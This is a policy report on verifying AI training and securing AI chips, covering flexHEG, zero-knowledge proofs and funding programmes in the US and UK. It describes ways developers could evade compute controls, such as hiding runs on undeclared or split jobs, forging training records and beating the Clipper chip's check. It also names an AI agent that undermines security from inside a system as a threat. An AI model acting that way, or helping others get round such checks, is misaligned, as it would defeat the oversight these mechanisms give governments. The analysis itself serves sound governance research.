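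The effect appears in ordinary use. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a large language model the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition did not depend on other users' requests, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

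A checker could instead accept small differences, but a cheat could then keep its changes small enough to pass. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to forge such records. A better approach is to make honest results match exactly. In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did this across three types of Nvidia GPU by calculating with extra precision and recording how the first machine rounded the difficult cases. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is more than 8,000 times larger. This work would suit a university grant because other groups could use a published method on any vendor's chips and no company sells the result.

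### Proofs without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model with a given hash came from a given procedure, without showing the weights or the data. The checker would not need a cluster or have to trust the chip.

The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang proved a single inference by a 13-billion-parameter language model in just under 15 minutes. A GPU can make one pass through such a model in well under a second, so the proof took roughly a thousand times longer or more. Training takes much longer to prove. The same year, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three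 years.

These figures are two years old, and proof systems have improved quickly since. But a trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger than the image model, so a hundredfold improvement would not make up for the difference in size. Most systems also use whole numbers, so the developer proves a rounded version of the calculation. For the next few years, this kind of proof is better suited to small claims, such as the result of one safety test on a fixed model, than to a whole training run.

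### Chips that nobody declared

All of these methods test what a developer has declared, so none can find a run on chips that inspectors do not know about. At the rate assumed above, 5,000 hidden H100s could do 10²⁵ operations in about two months. This is a real problem, since Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Developers can also hide a training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. According to a RAND study that Ansari describes, a developer could present the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. A single cloud company would see only its own share.

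Inspectors could look for hidden clusters from outside. Including servers and cooling, 5,000 H100s need roughly 7 megawatts, which shows up on an electricity meter and as heat in infrared images. But a cluster that simulates the weather uses power in much the same way, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. Software that recognises AI training from power, network and chip activity has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only on users who were not trying to fool it.

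Occasionally, a finished model contains evidence of the hardware used to train it. In November 2026 a research group called UnemploymentLabs reported that six Chinese models contain number patterns matching Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a licence for export to China. Training starts from random weights, and their exact values depend on how many processor cores the chip has. The group recovered traces of these starting values and searched for the configuration that reproduced them. It correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

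Financial Express presents this as a finding that the companies trained on Blackwell. But according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the group says that the result supports this inference "without proving" it, and does not establish where the chips were. The method also needs published weights, and now that developers know about it, they could evade it by generating the starting values on another machine.

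### How flexHEG would work

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) from Petrie and colleagues, combines several of these functions in one device. FlexHEG has four main parts.

The guarantee processor is a small computer beside the AI chip that holds the rules, keeps the counts and signs statements about them. Its designers recommend building it from open designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that outsiders can inspect the logic.

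Instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip pass through the interlock, which lets the guarantee processor observe, encrypt or stop them. This may reduce performance. An H100's direct links to other GPUs can carry up to 900 gigabytes per second in total, and nobody has published measurements of how much performance would be lost by routing everything through an interlock.

Secure updates let the parties change the rules after the chip has shipped, which is why the guarantees are called "flexible". The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only with valid signatures, and the parties could require several. If three of five governments had to sign, for example, no government could change the rules alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar vote for operating licences.

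The enclosure surrounds the other parts, and erases their secrets or disables the chip if someone breaks in.

Suppose two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model without approval. Each guarantee processor would count its own chip's work and attach a signed total to the data it passes on, so the next processor could continue the count without including the same work twice. When the total reached the limit, the interlocks would block further traffic until a valid licence arrived. After training, the developer could show inspectors a signed total and the hash of the model. Nobody would need to repeat the training to check the total, provided that everyone trusted the enclosure.

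Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but admit that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules. They expect strong physical protection to take several years. They have moved away from their original idea of fully automatic compliance checks on the device, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

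Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms received two ratings because a simple version of them is ready before a secure one.

| Rating | TRL | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
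| Near-term | 4–6 | Location checks in software, a registry of chips |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Metering on the chip, training records, flexHEG, off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

Ansari then asked which mechanisms would suit national regulation, agreements between two countries, a treaty with many members, and voluntary action by industry. His main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are also the least mature. He relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the new hardware. If work began in early 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari thinks the small group of countries that dominate advanced chipmaking could lose their leverage between about 2032 and 2036.

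The finding is plausible, but the ratings are less certain than the scale suggests. Ansari acknowledges that they are one person's reading of published work, with no expert panel or testing. His rule of rating the most advanced version on public record tends to raise the ratings, while his rule of taking the more cautious view where sources disagree tends to lower them. Another researcher could follow the same rules and reach different ratings.

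Some of the evidence was also old. Ansari, relying on earlier papers, writes that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet cover several GPUs at once. Two months later, a benchmark ran it across eight Blackwell chips. In April 2026 he rated location software as near-term, though Nvidia had already confirmed building some.

The treaty finding is also less absolute than its headline. Ansari places six mechanisms at the core of a treaty. Physical inspection and some controls on chipmaking equipment can already be deployed, but the other four need research. Many of the mature mechanisms on his list, such as customer identity checks and export licences, are administrative procedures rather than hardware. Overall, governments can already count and visit large data centres, but they cannot yet get trustworthy evidence from the chips inside. Ansari's broad ratings are a reasonable starting point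 for a research agency, but the agency would need its own engineering review before setting milestones or budgets.

### The back-door objection

Critics argue that any function that reports on or restricts a chip's owner gives attackers a new target. Governments may also misuse it. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over "serious security issues" with its H20 chip. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions. Nvidia denied this, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (PC Gamer, *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*).

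The standard precedent is the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device the US government announced in 1993. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. With each call, the phone sent an access field that let investigators with legal authority identify the chip, obtain both halves of its key and listen. The receiving phone would not decrypt the call unless the field was valid.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this validity check was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values. A user could try fake fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then make encrypted calls that investigators could not unlock.

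Blaze's attack on Clipper let users escape the monitoring. It did not expose anyone's calls, though Clipper is usually cited as a warning about privacy. A rushed control on AI chips could fail in the same way, burdening honest owners while determined ones avoid it. The comparison is weaker on privacy, because Clipper was designed to give investigators the content of calls, whereas a landmark receives only a signed random number and a time. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports location checks, makes this point and adds that chip operators already collect far more data about each GPU.

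A check that reveals only a region today answers the privacy concern better than the security one, because it runs on firmware that somebody can update, and a later version might do more. Supporters have several ways to limit this risk. One is local checking, in which the device applies the rule itself and sends nothing out unless the owner agrees. This removes the reporting channel but leaves a control inside the machine that could fail or lock out its owner. Another is minimal disclosure, which would limit a report to the answer an official needs, such as "inside Malaysia", without the address or the customer's name.

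Supporters also propose open design. Clipper lacked this because its encryption method was secret. Nvidia has published the code of its Fleet Intelligence program, which can read data but not change settings, and customers can inspect what it collects. But published code does not prove that the hardware matches its specification, and a Chinese buyer would have particular reason to want that proof.

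The objection applies much more strongly to remote shutdown than to location checks. One proposal would cut a GPU to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired. A fault in the licensing service could then leave 10,000 chips doing the work of 100, and a thief with the licensing key could keep smuggled chips running. A thief with a stolen location key can fake the position of only one chip. An agency can fund research on location checks without funding research on shutdown, and it should require any project to show that nobody can turn a location check into a shutdown mechanism with an ordinary firmware update.

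## What does the United States government fund, and how are its programmes scoped?

An agency that wants to pay for location checks but not for remote shutdown must write that limit into the programme's scope before anyone applies. American agencies scope their programmes so differently that their budgets are hard to compare. Some of the most relevant work is classified, and much of the rest is part of larger programmes for AI or semiconductors.

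### Eight choices

The table lists the choices that define a research programme. The right-hand column shows how an agency might make those choices for one hypothetical project, a tamper-responsive enclosure for GPUs.

| Choice | What the agency decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who tries to break the device, with what access, time and money | The owner, with a laboratory, six months and $5 million |
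| Target hardware | What the teams have to protect | A server with eight current GPUs at full power |
| Starting and final TRL | How mature the idea is now and should be at the end | From 3 to 6 |
| Measures of success | Numbers that somebody outside the team can check | Cost of opening the first and the hundredth device; false alarms per thousand devices a year |
| Phases | When the agency drops weak projects | 18 months on heated dummy chips, then 18 months on working GPUs for designs that survived attack |
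| Eligibility | Who may apply | Universities, companies and non-profit groups from any allied country |
| Ownership | Who may use the results | Anyone may copy the design |
| Secrecy | Who may see the aims, the work and the results | All public, except attacks that the vendor has not had time to fix |

If the agency doesn't specify what kind of attacker to defend against, one team can test its enclosure against a technician with a screwdriver and another against a laboratory that can alter circuits, and both can report success. Decisions about scope also constrain one another. For example, a top-secret programme will have few foreign participants, and a design that outsiders may not inspect is unlikely to convince a rival government.

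DARPA sometimes publishes most of the details of how a programme is scoped. In September 2026 it invited proposals for a programme, unrelated to chips, on weaknesses in the rules of electronic markets. Teams turn a claim about a market into a mathematical statement, and their software looks for a proof or a counterexample. According to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs*, DARPA wants the software to settle 70 per cent of these claims in the first phase, 80 per cent in the second and 95 per cent in the third. Each team starts with a market it chooses and later has to work on markets that DARPA picks. Teams that build the tools may not work on the evaluation.

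A chip security programme could use the same structure. Teams would first defend hardware they chose themselves, then hardware the agency chose, and a separate group would attack both.

### Bordeaux

On 2 March 2026 DARPA invited proposals for Bordeaux, which covers "cyber security, artificial intelligence (AI) models, and AI hardware". *March briefings set for top-secret program blending cyber security and artificial intelligence* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes the aim as technologies that combine all three for national security. DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026) gives one sentence of background, on "cyber security performance in AI", which could mean protecting AI systems from attackers or using AI to attack and defend other systems. The technical requirements are in a classified addendum, so outsiders can't tell which attacker DARPA has in mind, what hardware it wants to protect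 or how it would measure success.

The public schedule starts with three months for security arrangements, followed by two technical phases of 18 months each. DARPA also asked applicants for a rough cost estimate for a further 12 months of "transition", in case the government needed time to bring the results into use, but it did not commit to paying for that year.

The whole effort is top secret with special access, so DARPA has to admit each person individually, even those who already have a clearance. To receive the addendum, an organisation needed American staff with top-secret clearances and a room accredited for this kind of work. The paperwork was due by 27 March, 25 days after DARPA published the solicitation. Each organisation could nominate up to 12 people to write the proposal.

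These rules exclude many of the people who find flaws in this hardware. DARPA barred foreign organisations and individuals, so the researchers in Leuven, Birmingham and Toronto who defeated memory protections on servers and workstation GPUs could not have taken part. It also strongly discouraged bids from national laboratories and similar government-sponsored research centres, because they help run its programmes and could judge their competitors. American universities could apply, but a group without an accredited room had less than a month to find one.

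DARPA planned to use prototype agreements, which fall outside the standard procurement regulations and let it negotiate terms with each team. Applicants had to list the rights they claimed in data and software. Ownership of the results would therefore vary from team to team. A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition.

The 2027 defence bill may change the Pentagon's usual contract terms. Both the House and Senate versions make "government purpose rights" the default, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). These rights let the government use the results and share them with other contractors for its own purposes, while the developer keeps the commercial rights. That would help other defence contractors but wouldn't make a design public.

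DARPA has good reasons to keep some of this work secret. Publishing details of the attacks it fears could help an attacker, and a classified programme can draw on intelligence about what foreign agencies can do. A secret programme could still help an American laboratory protect its models, since DARPA could pass the results to cleared staff at chip companies, but it would do little for verification between rival states, which depends on an open design.

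Bordeaux may never produce anything, because DARPA suspended the solicitation on 5 June, a week before proposals were due, and told applicants to stop work. It had already moved the deadline from 15 May to 12 June, according to Sweetspot (2026), a service that tracks federal contracts. G2Xchange's *Bordeaux Program Solicitation* (2026) gives a "system discrepancy" as the reason for the suspension. DARPA reserved the right to lift the suspension, or to close the solicitation and issue a new one.

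No public notice of either step had appeared by early December 2026, so Bordeaux is best treated as suspended, with no known awards and no published budget. DARPA could also continue the work without making it public.

### National Science Foundation grants and AI Forge

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research, mostly at universities, and its security grants work very differently from Bordeaux. Applicants usually propose the problem themselves, including the attacker, the hardware and the measure of success, and reviewers judge whether those choices are sensible. The University of Delaware's project on detecting malicious circuits during design is one example. Researchers can normally publish their findings, and anyone can build on them.

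This suits new attacks and early methods, up to about TRL 3, better than devices whose parts have to work together. Grant titles are a poor guide to total funding for AI chip security. A grant for side-channel research that doesn't mention AI chips may produce a method that works on GPUs, while a grant with "AI" and "hardware" in its title may be for making chips faster.

AI Forge is more directed. NSF and DARPA run it together, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They brought together staff from leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, who agreed on 15 research challenges in three areas:

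- interpretability, meaning ways for people to understand why an AI system behaves as it does;
- control, which seeks strong evidence that a model's behaviour stays within set bounds;
- adversarial robustness, or keeping a system working as intended while somebody deliberately attacks it.

None of AI Forge's three areas is hardware. Control comes closest, because attestation, a signed report that the approved model is running on an unmodified machine, would strengthen other evidence about the model's behaviour. A university might therefore be able to include attestation in a proposal. But the programme's subject is the behaviour of AI systems, and making a model robust does not stop a thief from copying its weights from memory. Estimates of chip security funding should count AI Forge as zero until it funds a chip security project.

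AI Forge's organisation would suit chip security well, though. A non-profit group was due to administer a forum of universities, companies and agencies from summer 2026. The universities lead the research and use the companies' computing power, models and expertise. Researchers who attack chips need similar access to documents and hardware. AI Forge also plans to revise its list of challenges every six months, which is reasonable for a programme of attacks but too often for work on an enclosure that takes years to build.

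### What became of the CHIPS research money

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $11 billion for semiconductor research. By August 2026 the department had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of that, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The department had spent $506.8 million, or about 5 per cent of the total.

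Most of the cancelled money was for the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Congress required the centre to emphasise four technical areas, including "metrology for security and supply chain verification". (Metrology is the science of measurement.) That requirement would be a clear legal basis for research on detecting altered or counterfeit chips. Commerce agreed to pay Natcast, a non-profit, $7.4 billion to run the centre, and Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members. CNAS addressed its December 2024 call for a programme on hardware-enabled mechanisms to Natcast.

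In August 2025, Commerce cancelled the award on the grounds that the government had created Natcast illegally. Justice Department lawyers had previously approved the arrangement, then decided their reasoning was wrong. Natcast closed the following month. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but $64.1 million had already been spent on costs such as leases. GAO estimates that at least two years of planning time were lost.

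Commerce published a new charter in April 2026, under which it will run the centre itself. The law requires it to work with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and NSF, but by May it had not contacted any of them about this. GAO found no detailed plan for how the centre would meet its legal duties. The committee of industry, university and government experts that advised on the research lapsed in November 2025, and Commerce told GAO it will set up a new one. Commerce's current call for proposals accepts projects in all four technical areas, so a laboratory that measures tampering could apply.

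Since September 2025 Commerce has made three final awards from the research fund, worth $900 million in total. SandboxAQ is to receive $500 million to find new chipmaking materials with AI, I-Pulse $250 million to develop silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments, and xLight $150 million for a light source used in chipmaking. None of these awards is for security research. Commerce has also made nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion.

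On 29 July 2026 the Department of Commerce announced letters of intent with seven more companies, for up to $874 million.

| Company | Up to | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300m | 34% | Optical connections built in beside AI processors |
| Kepler | $245m | 28% | Faster memory for AI |
| Multibeam | $140m | 16% | Equipment for stacking and connecting chips |
| Extropic | $75m | 9% | Low-energy chips that calculate with random fluctuations |
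| Thintronics | $50m | 6% | Insulating material for chip connections |
| OBSIDIA | $34m | 4% | Detection of counterfeit and malicious components |
| Aeluma | $30m | 3% | Base material for optical parts |

OBSIDIA's award is the only one for security among the final and preliminary awards made since September 2025, and it makes up less than 1 per cent of their roughly $3.8 billion total. The company is to develop systems that find counterfeit or malicious components without damaging them, which detailed imaging cannot do.

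The department hasn't published a detection rate or false-alarm rate for the system, and it hasn't made clear what it means by a "component". A wrong part on a circuit board is much easier to find than a few extra transistors inside a chip. The system is also for "AI and advanced electronics", so some of the $34 million would pay for work on other devices.

Commerce still has to complete its checks and approve each payment, so a letter of intent is not an award. On 8 September 2026, *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) still described the awards as proposed.

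Cytera welcomes the new approach because most of the money goes to small and mid-sized companies, at points where public support can attract private investment. Howell's study of energy grants provides some evidence that public money can have this effect, but only for small first awards. OBSIDIA could receive more than 200 times as much as one of those awards.

Commerce will also take a minority stake in each company, which gives taxpayers a share of any profits. The stake creates a conflict for security research, because Commerce gains if OBSIDIA keeps its method secret and sells it, while other buyers and researchers would gain more from published test methods and error rates.

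About two-thirds of the money spent by December 2025, $347.3 million, went to 65 projects inside NIST. One project is developing three-dimensional imaging of features below a chip's surface, which would help with both manufacturing and security. GAO gives no costs for individual projects, but the average is about $5.3 million. By May 2026 the projects had led to 91 publications and 25 new or proposed standards. Others can use this work, but in November 2025 NIST closed a network it had set up to share such measurements with industry.

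### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would regulate exports, but it also contains a short research agenda. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the original bill of May 2025 required every covered chip to have location verification within 180 days of enactment. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a version for the House defence bill that allows more time and flexibility (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table shows its deadlines, assuming the president signs it on 31 December 2026.

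| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Commerce starts to assess possible mechanisms, their costs and incentives to adopt them |
| 29 July 2027 | It reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose and on future research |
| 27 September 2027 | It publishes proposed rules |
| 31 December 2027 | It issues final rules, and exported chips must have a mechanism |
| 31 December 2028 | It reports on stronger mechanisms, then does so again each year for three years |
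| Up to two years after an assessment | It may require the stronger mechanisms |

By the end of 2027, each covered chip sent abroad would need a mechanism that reliably shows whether somebody has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. Commerce could accept timed signals, audits or company declarations, and it could set different requirements for different regions. Only techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect would count, so new research could not influence this first requirement.

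The Act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, "geofencing" (limiting a chip to a particular area) or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Its first stage would therefore give little help to advocates of flexHEG, though a software location check would fit it well.

The later assessments could matter more for research. Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, their effect on performance and any new weaknesses they might introduce. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale. This is close to the cost per chip that nobody has yet published for AI hardware, and a credible estimate would require attacking real chips. The bill tells Commerce to "identify and support research activities" where necessary to speed up the stronger mechanisms. Its examples include better descriptions of likely attackers and ways to trace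 materials and data over a product's life, but it doesn't set aside any money for this research.

Academic experts have a mostly advisory role. Commerce "shall" ask for their views, along with those of companies, government laboratories and other research organisations, during the initial assessment, and "should" do so when it writes the rules. The experts would have no vote and no right under the text to chips or internal documents. They would also have to work fast, because Commerce must send its first report within seven months.

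The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, an average of $2 million a year. Congress would have to approve that spending separately. Even if none of it went on writing and enforcing the rules, it would be less than half the cost of IFP's proposed three-year programme.

The Act has broad political support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (Office of Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). By 11 November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final bill. The next day Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the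 talks, that the Act had changed very little, but congressional leaders had not yet released the text. The Act had not become law as of early December, but it is likely to, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text treats the two as equal, companies could choose inventory software, the weaker option in CSET's comparison. Commerce could still require timed signals for riskier destinations.

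The other chip measures in the defence bill concern sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is no more specific about research. It calls on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features", as quoted by Transformer. An agency could cite this to justify funding a field trial, but the plan provides no money for one.

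### Why there is no total

| Money | Sum | Status | Share for AI chip security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBSIDIA | Up to $34m | Letter of intent | Some of it |
| The other six companies in the July announcement | Up to $840m | Letters of intent | None stated |
| SandboxAQ, I-Pulse and xLight | $900m | Awarded | None stated |
| NIST's own chip research | $347.3m | Spent | Part of at least one project |
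| Natcast | $7.4bn | Cancelled | None |
| Chip Security Act | $12m | Estimated, not yet approved | Mostly regulation |
| Bordeaux | Not published | Suspended | Classified |
| AI Forge | Not published | Launch planned for summer 2026 | No hardware area |
| Secure Enclave | $3.5bn | Set aside by Congress | Unknown |

The sum of the second column would be large but meaningless, because it would mix money the government has spent with money it has cancelled or may never pay, and most of the money has nothing to do with security.

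Estimates of US funding for AI chip security can vary greatly with the definition used. Secure Enclave, for example, is a programme to secure a supply of advanced chips for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and Congress took its $3.5 billion from the CHIPS Act's factory subsidies. Trusted production may make it harder to insert a malicious circuit, so some of this money could count as AI chip security. Even 1 per cent would be $35 million, slightly more than OBSIDIA's maximum. GAO did not include the programme in its review, so there is no public breakdown of the spending.

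Older DARPA programmes raise a similar problem, since DPRIVE's work on encrypted computation and AISS's work on secure chip design have many uses besides AI. GAO's breakdown of the $506.8 million in spending also appears to leave out $17.3 million that Commerce paid to a manufacturing research institute before ending the institute's award in December 2025.

OBSIDIA's award, worth up to $34 million, is the only one in the table that is clearly for security and has a public price. Actual spending could be much higher if classified programmes are large, or close to zero if Bordeaux never restarts and OBSIDIA's award falls through. Agencies could narrow this range with little effort by recording which attacker and hardware each unclassified award concerns. The intelligence and defence committees in Congress could ask for the classified figure, but they might not be able to publish it.

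## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union scope their programmes?

British agencies have published far more about their plans than DARPA did about Bordeaux, its suspended classified programme, but hardly any of the money they have announced is for AI chips. One British programme covers much of the relevant research but launched without a published budget. Another has nearly £50 million but funds work on a related subject.

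### Three agencies ask for advice

On 29 January 2026 the UK government asked for written advice on a joint research programme to protect AI models and the computers that run them. The partners were the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

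The call names four threats: theft of a model's weights, unauthorised access to sensitive data, attacks that change a system's behaviour or disable it, and an AI agent that undermines security while working inside the system. Attestation offers little protection against the fourth, because it can confirm that the approved agent is running but not what the agent will do next.

The government then listed eight areas that the programme might explore. It did not sort them by where the problem lies, so the last column is this report's judgement.

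| Area | What it covers | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Guarded gateways between networks of different trust levels, fast enough for AI | Wider system |
| Trusted computing | Secure boot, identity and attestation, including formal methods | Mostly the chip |
| Digital rights management | Stopping copies of the weights and checking that a system runs the approved ones | Both |
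| Verifiable confidential computing | Resistance to side channels and stronger evidence that the protection works | Mostly the chip |
| Advanced cryptography | Computing on data while hiding it | Mostly software, though special chips could speed it up |
| Monitoring of interconnects | Spotting intruders and stolen data on the fast links between chips, servers and storage | Both |
| Telemetry | Records from the whole system for detecting and investigating attacks | Wider system |
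| Adversarial machine learning | Stopping people from extracting a model or its data through its answers | The model |

Most of this concerns remote theft. None of the eight areas explicitly includes physical tampering, circuits hidden during manufacture or location checks. A proposal for a new enclosure might qualify under trusted computing, but the call contains no request for one. The programme also places little emphasis on restricting what a chip's owner can do. Its stated purpose is to make Britain a trusted place for companies to develop advanced AI, and it is meant to protect those companies.

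The questions are more specific than the list. For each proposed technology, the government asked whether it was a concept, a prototype or ready to deploy, when it could enter production, and how much it would slow a system down. It also asked what operators could retrofit instead of waiting for new hardware, where Britain would need foreign partners, and how to test whether a solution worked.

Other questions were about demand: who would buy better security, how much risk they accepted and how much investment the threat justified. The answers help determine what to fund, because the case for public funding is weaker when customers are willing to buy the product.

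### What followed the call

The call closed on 28 February and was explicitly not a funding competition. The government said it would use the replies to refine its priorities and plan "near-term technical pilot activity" to evaluate different approaches in a controlled environment. It also said it might publish a short summary of the themes without attributing them.

As of 20 May, the UK government's notice showed no update since January. The call gave no budget, pilot dates or contract sizes, so the programme is best recorded as announced, with its spending unknown. The NCSC is a partner, so some of the work may be secret.

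The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since dissolved DSIT, the lead department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out the reorganisation on 22 July. Research funding moves to a renamed business department and AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, while the NCSC belongs to GCHQ. It is unclear which of these bodies is now responsible for funding the pilots.

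### From flexHEG to AI agents

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's version of DARPA, began work on chip security early by commissioning a three-part study of flexHEG, the proposed rule-checking processor in a tamper-responding enclosure. In the first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) called for concerted development to begin as soon as possible. They wrote the second part, on engineering, with potential funders in mind.

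ARIA's next large programme in this area addressed a different problem, trust between machines, people and the physical world. The agency held a two-day workshop on this problem in October 2025. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* discovery page lists 13 talks, one of them about silicon, and 14 short research projects that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The projects covered subjects such as supply-chain records, molecular memory, digital identity for robots and tournaments between AI agents, and none of their titles mentions AI chips.

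These projects were supposed to help shape the programme, but they had little time to do more than refine it. ARIA had first published its thesis in 2025, and it issued the call for proposals on 10 February 2026, during the projects' last month.

Scaling Trust is a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let AI agents deal with one another securely. For example, if two companies use agents to negotiate a sale, each agent has to learn enough to reach a deal without revealing its owner's limit price. Afterwards, each company wants evidence that its own agent followed instructions. Scaling Trust is not a larger version of the same agency's earlier flexHEG study.

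### The terms of Scaling Trust

The programme has three tracks: an "arena" where agents compete and attack one another, open-source tools, and fundamental research. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the call for proposals, covered the second and third tracks and gave these sizes:

| Award | Number | Size of each | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 4–6 teams | £200,000–£2 million | 3–12 months |
| Research centres | 3 | About £2–3 million | 6–18 months |
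| Exploratory research | 4–12 teams | About £100,000–£300,000 | 6–18 months |

Multiplying these gives a first round of between £7.2 million and £24.6 million. The arena has a separate initial prize pool of £8 million.

Trusted hardware appears in one of the four research sub-tracks, "cyber-physical primitives", which is meant to get one research centre. The sub-track's other two topics are authenticated readings of physical processes and the use of physical properties, such as physically unclonable functions, as roots of trust. ARIA's example of trusted hardware is a tamper-resistant sensor. Even if the whole centre worked on hardware, its £2–3 million would be 4 to 6 per cent of the programme's funding.

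ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) question-and-answer document for applicants confirms that hardware security research is in scope, but says that a security building block with no application to agents belongs in a different call. It also warns that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. A group that wants to put a GPU in a protective enclosure would therefore have to explain how this helps agents. It would have a valid argument, since an agent on a rented server holds keys that a dishonest operator might steal. The benefit to agents would be harder to show for a project to verify training runs for a treaty.

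ARIA's schedule suits software better than hardware. Projects last at most 18 months before renewal, half the length of IFP's proposed enclosure programme. ARIA expects the technology to start at about TRL 3 to 5 and wants it to reach TRL 7. Teams discuss milestones with ARIA's staff at least every quarter, in what the agency calls conversations rather than formal reviews.

ARIA requires teams to release all the software they produce under both the MIT and Apache 2.0 permissive licences, though in exceptional cases it may agree to keep some results private. Teams keep their earlier inventions, and competitors in the arena must publish a winning agent before collecting the prize. This is close to the openness that chip security needs, but the rule covers software. A funder of chip research would have to extend it to circuit layouts, enclosure drawings and test data, the parts of a hardware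 design that an attacker or inspector would most want to see.

Since September ARIA has also taken applications on a rolling basis, in quarterly batches. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, the first cut-off was 31 October, decisions were due on 30 November, and ARIA may fund nothing in a given quarter. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) gave a non-binding forecast of £10 million for the rolling call, shared with Safeguarded AI, an older ARIA programme.

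### How much of it reached hardware

By 7 October 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed seven tool projects. Among them, teams at Cambridge and Edinburgh universities are working on cryptographic infrastructure and secure protocols, a company will supply manufacturing data, and a second Cambridge team hides watermarks in robots' movements. ARIA mentions one kind of tool that depends on chip security, a "TEE sandbox", which uses confidential computing to isolate an agent. Such a sandbox relies on the protection in existing processors without strengthening it.

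The research track began with two theory teams. Their questions include whether confidentiality can be built into an AI model itself and whether a model can learn to produce checkable proofs along with its answers. ARIA describes neither as hardware research. Scaling Trust has therefore not visibly funded any work on AI chip security so far, although the rolling call could change that.

Contracts also seem to have started late. ARIA had said that successful teams must sign by 12 June. Its April to June register of agreements worth over £25,000 lists only one new agreement for Scaling Trust, which is £27,800 to an events company for community building.

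ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* page lists an active project called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", under Edoardo Manino at Manchester and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham. It is funded as an "opportunity seed", a grant initially worth up to £500,000 for speculative research outside ARIA's main programmes. ARIA's list gives no sum or description for the project. It is one of 15 seeds that explore mathematical ways to verify, understand and control AI systems, so it may concern whether a model still behaves correctly once a chip has rounded its calculations. That work would be useful, but it would not protect keys from theft. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, a later seed call included hardware and silicon security among ARIA's fields of interest.

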